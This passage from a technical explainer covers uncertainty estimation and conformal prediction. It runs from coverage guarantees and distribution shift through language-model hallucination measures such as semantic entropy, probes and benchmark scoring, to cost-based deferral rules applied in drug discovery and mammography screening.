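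The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new inputs. A developer uses the cut-off from only one set, and coverage varies from set to set. For sets of 99 examples, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 examples, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes.

### Turning a risk estimate into an interval

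For numerical predictions, the score can use any of the risk estimates from earlier sections. If ŷ is the prediction and u(x) the estimate, such as the standard deviation of an ensemble, then

s(x, y) = |y − ŷ(x)| / u(x)

and the interval is ŷ(x) ± q u(x). The ensemble in the parcel example predicted 21 hours with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the cut-off is 2, the interval runs from 16 to 26 hours. With normal errors and correct standard deviations, the cut-off would be about 1.64, so a value of 2 means that the ensemble's estimates were too small or the errors had unusually heavy tails.

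This puts estimates with different units on a common scale, which Capsa's outputs need. But the interval that contains 90% of outcomes may not widen in proportion to the standard deviation. Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer a network that learns the lower and upper limits directly, for example the 5% and 95% points. The conformal step then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount.

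The coverage guarantee holds even when the risk estimate is bad, but the prediction sets become useless. If the scores for 1,000 classes are random noise, the system has to return about 900 of them on average to reach 90% coverage. It could also reach 90% by returning all 1,000 classes for nine inputs in ten and none for the tenth. Detommaso and colleagues therefore advise developers to start from a model's outputs or retrain the model if its existing uncertainty estimates are poor. A fair comparison between methods has to include set size as well as coverage.

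### When the data change

Exchangeability fails when new inputs come from a different source. Suppose a hospital chooses its cut-off using equal numbers of infants and adults, and the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 82% of infants and 98% of adults, so coverage is 90% overall. In a children's hospital where 90% of patients are infants, coverage falls to about 84%. In a hospital where only 5% are infants, it rises to 97%, but the sets are larger than necessary.

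If the mix of inputs has changed but each input still leads to the same answers with the same probabilities, the developer can repair the guarantee with weights. Each held-out example gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

For the children's hospital, an infant's weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and an adult's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The new cut-off is the lowest score for which examples scoring at or below it hold 90% of the total weight, which includes the new patient's weight. Infants tend to have higher scores here, so the cut-off rises.

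The proof assumes that the developer knows w exactly. That is plausible for age groups, but for photographs it means knowing how much more likely each picture is in the new setting than in the old one. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that in practice developers have to estimate the ratio. Reweighting also fails for inputs that could not have occurred in the old data, such as a horse shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Unequal weights also make the held-out data less informative. In the hospital example, 1,000 held-out patients would provide about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones.

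For gradual drift, there is a bound that does not require the ratio. Let εᵢ measure how far the source of held-out example i is from the new one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let w̃ᵢ be that example's share of the weight. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ w̃ᵢ εᵢ

If every example is 0.05 away from the new source, a 90% coverage target guarantees only about 80% coverage. Recent examples are usually closer, so forecasters can give them more weight or drop the old ones. It is still hard to use the bound to guarantee a specific coverage level, because nobody knows the εᵢ in advance.

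Another approach uses unlabelled data from the new setting. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the classifier itself to label the new inputs, then sets the cut-off from those labels. Always using the classifier's top answer as the label would make the cut-off too low, because the top answer has the best score even when it is wrong. The method therefore randomises the labels by an amount that depends on the classifier's uncertainty.

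Siahkali and colleagues derive lower bounds on coverage from the classifier's loss on the original data and the size of the shift. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method reduced the loss of coverage but returned larger prediction sets. It improves on the weighted repair because it needs no density ratio, but the bounds still assume a limit on how far each class's features have moved, and unlabelled data cannot confirm that limit.

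### Coverage for each input

Even without distribution shift, a system can reach 90% coverage while always failing for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%.

A patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, a 90% chance that the interval contains the true outcome for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this for every possible source of data. If the inputs are continuous measurements, the system will almost never see the same one twice, so no finite dataset can rule out that outcomes at one exact input differ completely from those at its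 neighbours. An earlier theorem, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, shows that a method with this guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every such input.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that coverage should hold for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to get 95% coverage in every group of at least 10% is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 0.5%/10% = 5% of it. But the intervals become very wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better while covering every conceivable group of that size.

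The theorem still allows guarantees for a shorter list of groups. If a developer names the groups in advance and calculates a separate cut-off for each, coverage is guaranteed within every group. A hospital can calculate a cut-off for each diagnosis, so that the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with cancer and 95% of those without. Since a new patient's diagnosis is unknown, the system compares the score for each candidate diagnosis with that diagnosis's cut-off. Separate cut-offs leave less data for each one. If 1,000 held-out examples cover 20 equal groups, each cut-off depends on 50 examples, and coverage within a group varies by about 4 percentage points.

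Other methods come closer to conditional coverage by making extra assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes one that gives an approximate guarantee if the scores follow a mixture distribution. The impossibility result does not apply to such methods, but their guarantees depend on the extra assumptions.

### A test with several annotators

Conditional coverage is normally hard to measure because a test set has only one label per input. Hofman and colleagues used datasets in which several people had labelled each item, so the votes estimate the probability of each answer. If seven of ten annotators choose cat, two choose dog and one chooses horse, the set {cat, dog} covers 90% of the votes and meets a 90% coverage target, while {cat} covers 70% and does not.

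They compared four conformal methods with a target of 90%, repeating each test ten times. The simplest uses the score above. Another, *adaptive prediction sets*, adds up the probabilities of the classes from the most likely down to the true one, which tends to produce larger sets for harder inputs. The table gives the range over all four methods.

| Dataset | Average coverage | Inputs that met the 90% condition | Average set size |
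|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 90% | 74–79% | 1.46–1.82 |
| QualityMRI | 86–92% | 72–81% | 1.72–1.81 |
| Synthetic | 89–90% | 61–64% | 1.86–1.91 |

Average coverage was close to the target on two datasets. On QualityMRI, it varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Between a fifth and two-fifths of individual inputs got a set that held less than 90% of the votes. On MiceBone, adaptive sets reached at least 90% of the votes most often, for 79% of inputs, and were also the largest.

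In the QualityMRI results, every method's average set size is exactly 1 more than the share of inputs that met the condition. If each input has two possible answers and no set is empty, this suggests that inputs met the condition only when their sets contained both answers, and such a set doesn't help the user choose between them.

The test is strict, since a set with 89% of the votes fails, and a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of the true probabilities. The test still gives direct evidence that the gap between average and conditional coverage occurs in practice.

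### Controlling other costs

Whether a set contains the truth is sometimes the wrong measure of error. If a network marks the pixels of a scan that show a tumour, the doctor cares about how much of the tumour it missed. *Conformal risk control* limits the expected value of such a cost. ("Risk" in this name means expected cost.)

The network marks every pixel whose tumour probability is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ marks more pixels and misses less. Let R̂(λ) be the average share of the tumour missed on n held-out scans, and B the largest possible cost, here 1. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

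R̂(λ) ≤ α − (B − α)/n

With 99 scans and a target of 10%, the limit is 0.1 − 0.9/99 = 0.091. On new scans from the same source, the network will then miss no more than 10% of the tumour on average. Split conformal prediction is a special case in which the loss is 1 when the prediction set leaves out the true answer and 0 otherwise. A limit of 0.091 allows 9 misses in 99, so the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score.

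This guarantee also holds only on average, so a network that misses the whole tumour in one patient in ten and nothing in the others would satisfy it. The method also requires a loss that never rises as λ grows. For other losses, Angelopoulos and Bates describe *Learn then Test*, which checks many candidate thresholds on the held-out data and keeps only those that pass a statistical test.

Learn then Test can control several errors at once. In one example, a system first flags inputs that look out-of-distribution and then returns a set of answers for each of the rest. The developer can require that the system flag at most 5% of in-distribution inputs and that 90% of the remaining sets contain the correct answer. The procedure cannot guarantee that the system will flag any particular share of out-of-distribution inputs, because the held-out data contain none.

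## Uncertainty in large language models

The risk estimates so far are for a predicted class or number, but a large language model generates text. Given a prompt, it outputs a predictive distribution over the next *token* (a word or part of a word), adds a token chosen from that distribution to the text, and repeats. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. Many of these mean the same thing, so unlike a classifier that splits its probability between "cat" and "dog", a language model can split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without being uncertain about the answer.

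Retraining or ensembling a large model is too expensive for most developers, and many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights, which rules out dropout. Most methods therefore estimate uncertainty from a single trained model, using its token probabilities, the variation among its answers to the same prompt, its stated confidence, or its internal activations.

### Token probabilities

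The simplest estimate is the probability of the answer itself. For a prompt x and an answer s made of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on,

P(s | x) = Πᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, point out that multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, although every token is equally probable. The usual correction is to average the log probabilities over the tokens, but this can overcorrect and make short answers look risky.

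An average can also hide the one token that matters. If an answer contains 19 easy tokens at 0.99 and a surname at 0.2, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.91 per token. Gupta and colleagues used quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability, to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger model. No single quantile worked best on every dataset, and a rule trained on several quantiles was the most consistent.

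### Themis AI's question-answering study

*Uncertainty-aware Language Modeling for Selective Question Answering* (Yang, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023), a study from Themis AI, applied Capsa's wrappers to language models. The first was BERT, a network with about 109 million weights that answers a question by selecting words from a given text. The researchers converted it with Capsa, trained it on 130,319 examples from the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and measured its accuracy on 5,928 new questions as it answered fewer and fewer of them.

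| Share answered | Token probability | Predicted variance | Ensemble | Dropout | Dropout + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.6% | 69.2% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| 50% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 83.6% | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| 20% | 73.6% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 64.9% | 89.5% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |

The combination did best at most levels, but when the model answered half the questions, it beat dropout alone by only 0.5 percentage points. The combination took 21% longer to run than the original model, and the ensemble took five times as long as the original.

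In the token-probability column, only two of the 60 answers with the highest probability were right, whereas a score unrelated to correctness would leave accuracy near 71% at every level. Yang and colleagues conclude that softmax probabilities cannot reliably indicate confidence. However, softmax confidence was competitive in Hofman and colleagues' image tests, so this particular baseline may be faulty.

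The second model was Llama 2-Chat 7B, which has 7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues converted it without further training and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. Accuracy was 57% on all the answers, 67% on the half with the lowest estimated epistemic uncertainty, and 80% on the tenth with the lowest.

The paper concludes that generating answers until one is certain enough produces "100% correct answers, eliminating hallucinations". This claim rests on the most certain 1% of answers, which the reported percentages imply was only 13 answers. A method with a true error rate of 20% would get 13 in a row right about one time in 18. The most certain 2% included an error. The automatic grader was also unreliable. It gave full marks to an answer that described 123 Sesame Street as a real place where a traveller would find the television characters' home.

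The 2023 study is published evidence for Themis AI's 2025 statement in MIT News that it helps language models flag unreliable answers, but the study covers only two models, both now very old. In the same article, Stewart Jamieson, the company's head of technology, said "We've seen signs" that Capsa could pick out the most reliable chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. The article gave no data for this, and the 2023 study did not test it.

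### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. The model first answers the same question ten times, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. A second language model then helps to sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, and the last step computes the entropy of the groups:

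SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log₂ P(c | x)

Here P(c | x) is the share of group c. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" implies "The capital of France is Paris" only when it is read as a reply to a question about France's capital. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, which takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ.

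One question in the paper is which mutated protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Suppose ten answers fall into three groups by meaning.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over wordings would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. It would still be 3.32 bits if those ten answers all meant KRAS G12C, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

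The paper's main version weights each answer by its average token probability. If that average were 0.8 for each answer in the first group, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the third, the group totals would be 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4, and the entropy would be 1.11 bits. The two versions performed about equally well, and simple counting also works for models that return only text.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The method sometimes fails to group answers with the same meaning. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups, which raised the uncertainty estimate even though the answers did not conflict.

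Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers used the average entropy over a claim's questions as the claim's risk estimate. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, although a more elaborate form of that question did slightly better than the entropy estimate once the riskiest 20% of claims were left out.

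### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten answers are wrongly KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy is 0, just as if all ten were right. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They exclude mistakes learned from the training data and systematic faults in reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' study, Llama 2 named Mozart as the composer of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" with a probability of 0.99. Mozart only wrote variations on an older melody. A model this confident would probably repeat the mistake in nearly every sample.

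Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, show how much the spread can reveal. Suppose a question has one correct answer, a*, and let d(a, b) measure how much two answers differ. If A is a random answer from the model, then

min_a E[d(a, A)] ≤ E[d(a*, A)]

The left side measures the spread of the model's answers around the best single choice. The right side is the model's expected error, which we cannot compute without knowing a*. If d is 0 for answers with the same meaning and 1 otherwise, the left side is 1 minus the share of answers in the largest same-meaning group.

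In the sotorasib example, the left side is 0.4. The right side is also 0.4 because KRAS G12C is correct, but it would be 1 if all three meanings were wrong. Apart from sampling error, wide disagreement therefore shows that the model is often wrong. With ten identical answers, the left side is 0 and the right side could be 0 or 1, so agreement does not show that the model is right.

The inequality assumes one correct answer, so disagreement proves less when a question has several. Tomov and colleagues handle such questions by treating each response as a set and keeping every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If three samples list A and B, B and C, and A and C, the combined answer is A, B and C, which no sample gave. In their tests, answers constructed this way consistently beat those from standard ways of generating text.

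### Fitting the sampling temperature

The softmax temperature affects how much the sampled answers vary. Earlier work on semantic entropy fixed it at 1 or 0.5. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues instead fitted one temperature on held-out questions with known answers (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026).

They also checked calibration, which most earlier studies had ignored. They treated the share of matching answers as the model's confidence, so six matching answers out of ten counted as 60%. The fitted temperature improved both calibration and the ranking of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three models tested.

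| Questions | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | One temperature per token | One fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.843 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.780 |

On the first two datasets, a temperature of 0.5 gave most of the gain over a temperature of 1. The more flexible method, which predicts a separate temperature for each token, did worse than a single temperature on all three datasets. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on words that carry little meaning.

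The SQuAD gain partly reflects a change in the graded answers. The researchers graded an answer from the largest group, and a new temperature can change which group is largest. When they instead graded the answer made of the most likely token at each step, which the temperature does not affect, the AUROC rose from 0.590 to 0.707, a smaller but substantial gain. All three models had 7 or 8 billion weights and gave short factual answers, for which right and wrong are easy to define.

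### Stated confidence and probes

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. In *P(True)*, the developer gives the model several of its own answers and asks whether a particular one is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the risk estimate. The method had an average AUROC of 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, even with up to 20 worked examples in the prompt. It seemed to improve with model size, so it may do better on current models.

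A model can also state its confidence as a figure, such as "80% sure", and reading this figure requires no access to the model's probabilities. These figures are often too high. Lamb and colleagues add that training on people's ratings of answers, a common last stage of development, often makes calibration worse.

A *probe* reads the confidence from the model's internal activations. It is usually a single linear layer:

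confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer. The developer fits w and b on questions with known answers, so that the output is high when the model is right and low when it is wrong. A probe adds almost no computation and can run before the model starts its answer. But it may learn patterns that hold only for its training questions. A probe in Farquhar and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when tested on a different dataset from the one used to train it.

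Probes also need wrong answers to learn from, but strong models make few mistakes on easy questions. A probe trained only on correct answers can learn to report high confidence every time. New hard questions are expensive to write. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) reports that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost around $120,000.

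Hager and colleagues' solution is to degrade a copy of the model so that it does worse on easy questions, either by switching off random units in its attention layers or by briefly training it to raise its loss on questions it used to answer well. They fit the probe on the copy's activations and then attach it to the original model, whose answers do not change. The damage has to be mild, because a heavily altered copy would represent its uncertainty differently from the original.

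The researchers had to choose how much to damage the model without using any hard questions, so they picked the setting at which the probe's confidence varied most across easy ones. On hard multiple-choice science questions, the resulting probes were notably better calibrated than probes trained on the unaltered model, with little loss on easy questions. The experiments used fairly small open models to simulate a problem that developers of the strongest models face.

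### How often current models guess

Tests of the strongest models mostly measure whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm defines a model's *hallucination rate* as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The table also includes figures from two of the firm's articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

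| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% it did not answer correctly, or about 57%. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The far smaller LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%.

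These rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed the easiest questions from the test, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the newer model guesses more.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer with invented details.

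Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess the rest with a 10% chance of success.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if it declines | Expected score if it guesses |
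|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −260 |

Only the scoring rule in the first row, which most benchmarks use, favours guessing. Stating the threshold also lets an evaluator check whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises.

Some of the errors start earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but the benchmarks give developers little reason to train it that way. DeepSeek-V3, asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in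 three attempts.

The mathematics proves that guessing is the best strategy under such grading, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing results from the grading. Developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%, so their training choices probably matter a great deal.

Some scoring now penalizes wrong guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. If a model cannot answer 40% of the questions and normally declines them all, guessing on 1% of all the questions would add 0.1 points to its index score if the guesses were right and subtract 0.125 if they were wrong. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above about 56%.

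### Agents that take many steps

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, for example by running programs and editing files. Small risks of error can add up over these steps. If each of 20 steps had an independent 95% chance of being right and nothing corrected the mistakes, the task would succeed only 36% of the time. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and undo some errors, and a mistake in one step can cause others.

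Very little evidence shows how well uncertainty methods work for agents. Farquhar, Lamb, Hager and their colleagues tested either answers to questions or short texts. Semantic entropy would also be harder to apply to agents, because two agents can fix the same fault with quite different edits. A program would have to compare the effects of the edits rather than their text.

The scoring problem also applies to agents. In SWE-bench, one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for declining, a model repairs software and automatic tests check the repair. An agent that submits a broken repair scores the same as one that reports that it could not find the fault. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence thresholds to this benchmark too. Artificial Analysis (2025) sees less harm in guessing in coding, since an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. That is reasonable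 when tests will catch a failure, but less so when the agent's actions are hard to reverse.

Some newer tests of agents penalise invented facts. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 tasks in 24 areas of law, and checks each finished document against its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This gives developers a reason to reduce hallucinations, but the benchmark grades only the finished document, so it does not measure whether the agent could have identified the doubtful step while working.

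## Acting on risk estimates where errors are dangerous

A risk estimate changes what a system does only when someone decides how much risk is too much. C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this in 1970. For each input, a system can either answer or *defer*, which means handing the case to a person, a better model or a safe default. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a deferral costs D and a right answer costs nothing. If r is the chance of an error, answering has an expected cost of r × E, so the system should defer when

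r × E > D, or r > D/E

If an error costs 100 and a referral costs 5, the system refers a case when the chance of error is at least 5/100, or 5%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule in terms of confidence. If an error costs 1 and a referral costs c, the system refers a case when its highest class probability is 1 − c or less. In this example c is 0.05, so the system refers cases at 95% confidence or less.

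### When the risk estimate is wrong

The rule needs the true chance of error, but the system has only an estimate. The table shows the result for four cases with the same costs of 100 and 5.

| Reported risk | True risk | Decision | Expected cost | Cost of the better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Answer | 2 | 2 |
| 2% | 4% | Answer | 4 | 4 |
| 2% | 8% | Answer | 8 | 5 |
| 8% | 2% | Defer | 5 | 2 |

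In the third row, the system answers a case it should have referred and loses an extra 3 units on average. Over 1,000 such cases it makes about 80 errors, not the 20 expected from its estimates, and the total loss is 8,000 units instead of the 5,000 from referring every case. The second row is also badly calibrated, but this does no harm because 2% and 4% are both below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) builds on this point with a method that follows Chow's rule by learning only which side of the threshold a case falls on, without estimating the probabilities.

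The simple version also assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 3% of referred cases wrong, a referral costs 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8, and the threshold rises to 8%. Reviewers may do worst on the same cases that are hard for the network, so using their average error rate can make referral look better than it is.

Some mistakes can also do more harm than others. Suppose we rate the harm of missing a disease at 100, a false alarm at 10 and a referral at 5. If p is the probability of disease, the expected harm is 100p for classifying the patient as healthy and 10(1 − p) for classifying them as ill. The system should classify patients as healthy when p is below 5%, classify them as ill when p is above 50%, and refer everyone in between.

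### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

A developer who doesn't trust the reported probabilities can choose the threshold by counting errors on held-out cases. They rank the cases by estimated risk, try several cut-offs and add up the losses that result from each.

| Riskiest cases referred | Errors among the rest | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
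| 100 | 22 | 2,200 | 500 | 2,700 |
| 200 | 14 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| 300 | 11 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 2,600 |
| 500 | 6 | 600 | 2,500 | 3,100 |

Referring 200 cases costs the least. The second hundred referrals are worth their cost because they remove 8 errors, but the third hundred remove only 3, which is too few. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses Chow's work to show more generally that, under the optimal rule, the threshold equals the rate at which further referrals remove errors. At a threshold of 5%, another 100 referrals remove about 5 errors, and at 1% they remove about 1. The developer should then check the chosen cut-off on fresh cases, because a cut-off picked as the best of many on one dataset usually looks a little better than it is.

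Rare, severe errors make it much harder to show that the error rate is low enough. If a developer sees no errors in n accepted cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so about 60 cases without an error support a rate below 5%. If an error costs 100,000 and a referral still costs 5, the threshold falls to 1 in 20,000. The developer then needs about 60,000 accepted cases without an error, or about 95,000 if one error turns up. Those cases must also come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

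### Choosing molecules to test

In drug discovery, an error usually wastes a laboratory test, so a company can act on imperfect estimates. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery*, Soleimany, Amini and colleagues (2021) trained an evidential network on 2,335 small molecules to predict how well a molecule stops the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*. They then applied the network to a library of existing drugs, ranked them by predicted activity, and removed those with the least certain predictions.

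A strict confidence filter raised the share of active drugs, among those selected that had laboratory results, from 78% to over 95%. Filtering by an ensemble's uncertainty also helped, but less.

However, the researchers scored the selections against results from an earlier antibiotic study instead of ordering new tests. The estimate was therefore associated with better choices but did not change any actual testing decisions. Soleimany and colleagues say prospective work is still needed.

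The hit rate also doesn't count the active drugs that an uncertainty filter discards. Drugs that the network predicted to be active tended to have higher uncertainty, and some of the high-uncertainty regions had little overlap with the training molecules. A strict filter may therefore favour drugs that resemble known antibiotics. A company that wants a new kind of antibiotic might lose more by discarding one unusual success than by paying for several failed tests.

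How much the filter helps also depends on the property being predicted. For solubility in water, the evidential network's typical error fell from 0.66 on all molecules to 0.22 on the 5% with the most certain predictions, while the ensemble's fell from 0.65 to 0.45. For lipophilicity, or how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the evidential network's error fell only from 0.55 to 0.50, while the ensemble's fell further, from 0.53 to 0.36.

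Rus told MIT News that guiding drug discovery made Themis AI's founders realise how powerful their tool could be. The article gives no example of a drug candidate that a company found or dropped because of Capsa.

### Reading mammograms

The evidence is better for breast screening and includes results from routine care. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara.

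The software scores how suspicious each examination looks from 0 to 1 and applies two thresholds. It tags about 57% of examinations, the least suspicious, as normal. If a radiologist judges one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" alert marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. The software gives no advice on the examinations in between, which corresponds to referral in the rule with two kinds of mistake.

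The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The share of women called back for more tests was about the same. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had cancer.

The software changed what doctors did, but the size of the effect is less certain. The study was not randomised, and some of its authors work for Vara. Some radiologists used the software for examinations it had already tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which left the comparison group with more cancers to find. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical correction, which the researchers chose after they learned of this habit.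 They tested the correction with simulations and several alternative analyses, and the result held up.

Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 per 1,000 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive. Some women with this form may have had treatment they didn't need. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women later develop advanced cancer.

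Radiologists still read every examination tagged as normal, and in the software group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, or about one in 7,700. This count excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. By Chow's rule, skipping these readings makes sense only if missing one cancer is less bad than having to do 7,700 readings. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls 15% lower.

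The German study compared screening with and without software, so it cannot isolate the benefit of giving no output on uncertain cases. An earlier retrospective analysis, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI with and without leaving uncertain cases to a radiologist. The AI's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than a single radiologist's, and its specificity 2.0 points lower, when it classified every examination. When it decided only high-confidence cases and the radiologist read the other 37%, the combined sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone and the specificity 1.0 point higher.

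A Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues measured the AI's uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. It covered 41,469 past examinations from 15,522 women, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *AI hybrid strategy improves mammogram interpretation* gives an AUROC of 0.96 for the examinations classed as certain and 0.87 for the others. The AI would have dismissed, with high certainty, one cancer that radiologists had found, in a 52-year-old woman whose images Healthcare in Europe reproduces. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, one of the researchers said "We're not there yet", but that some women might one day go home without a radiologist seeing their images.

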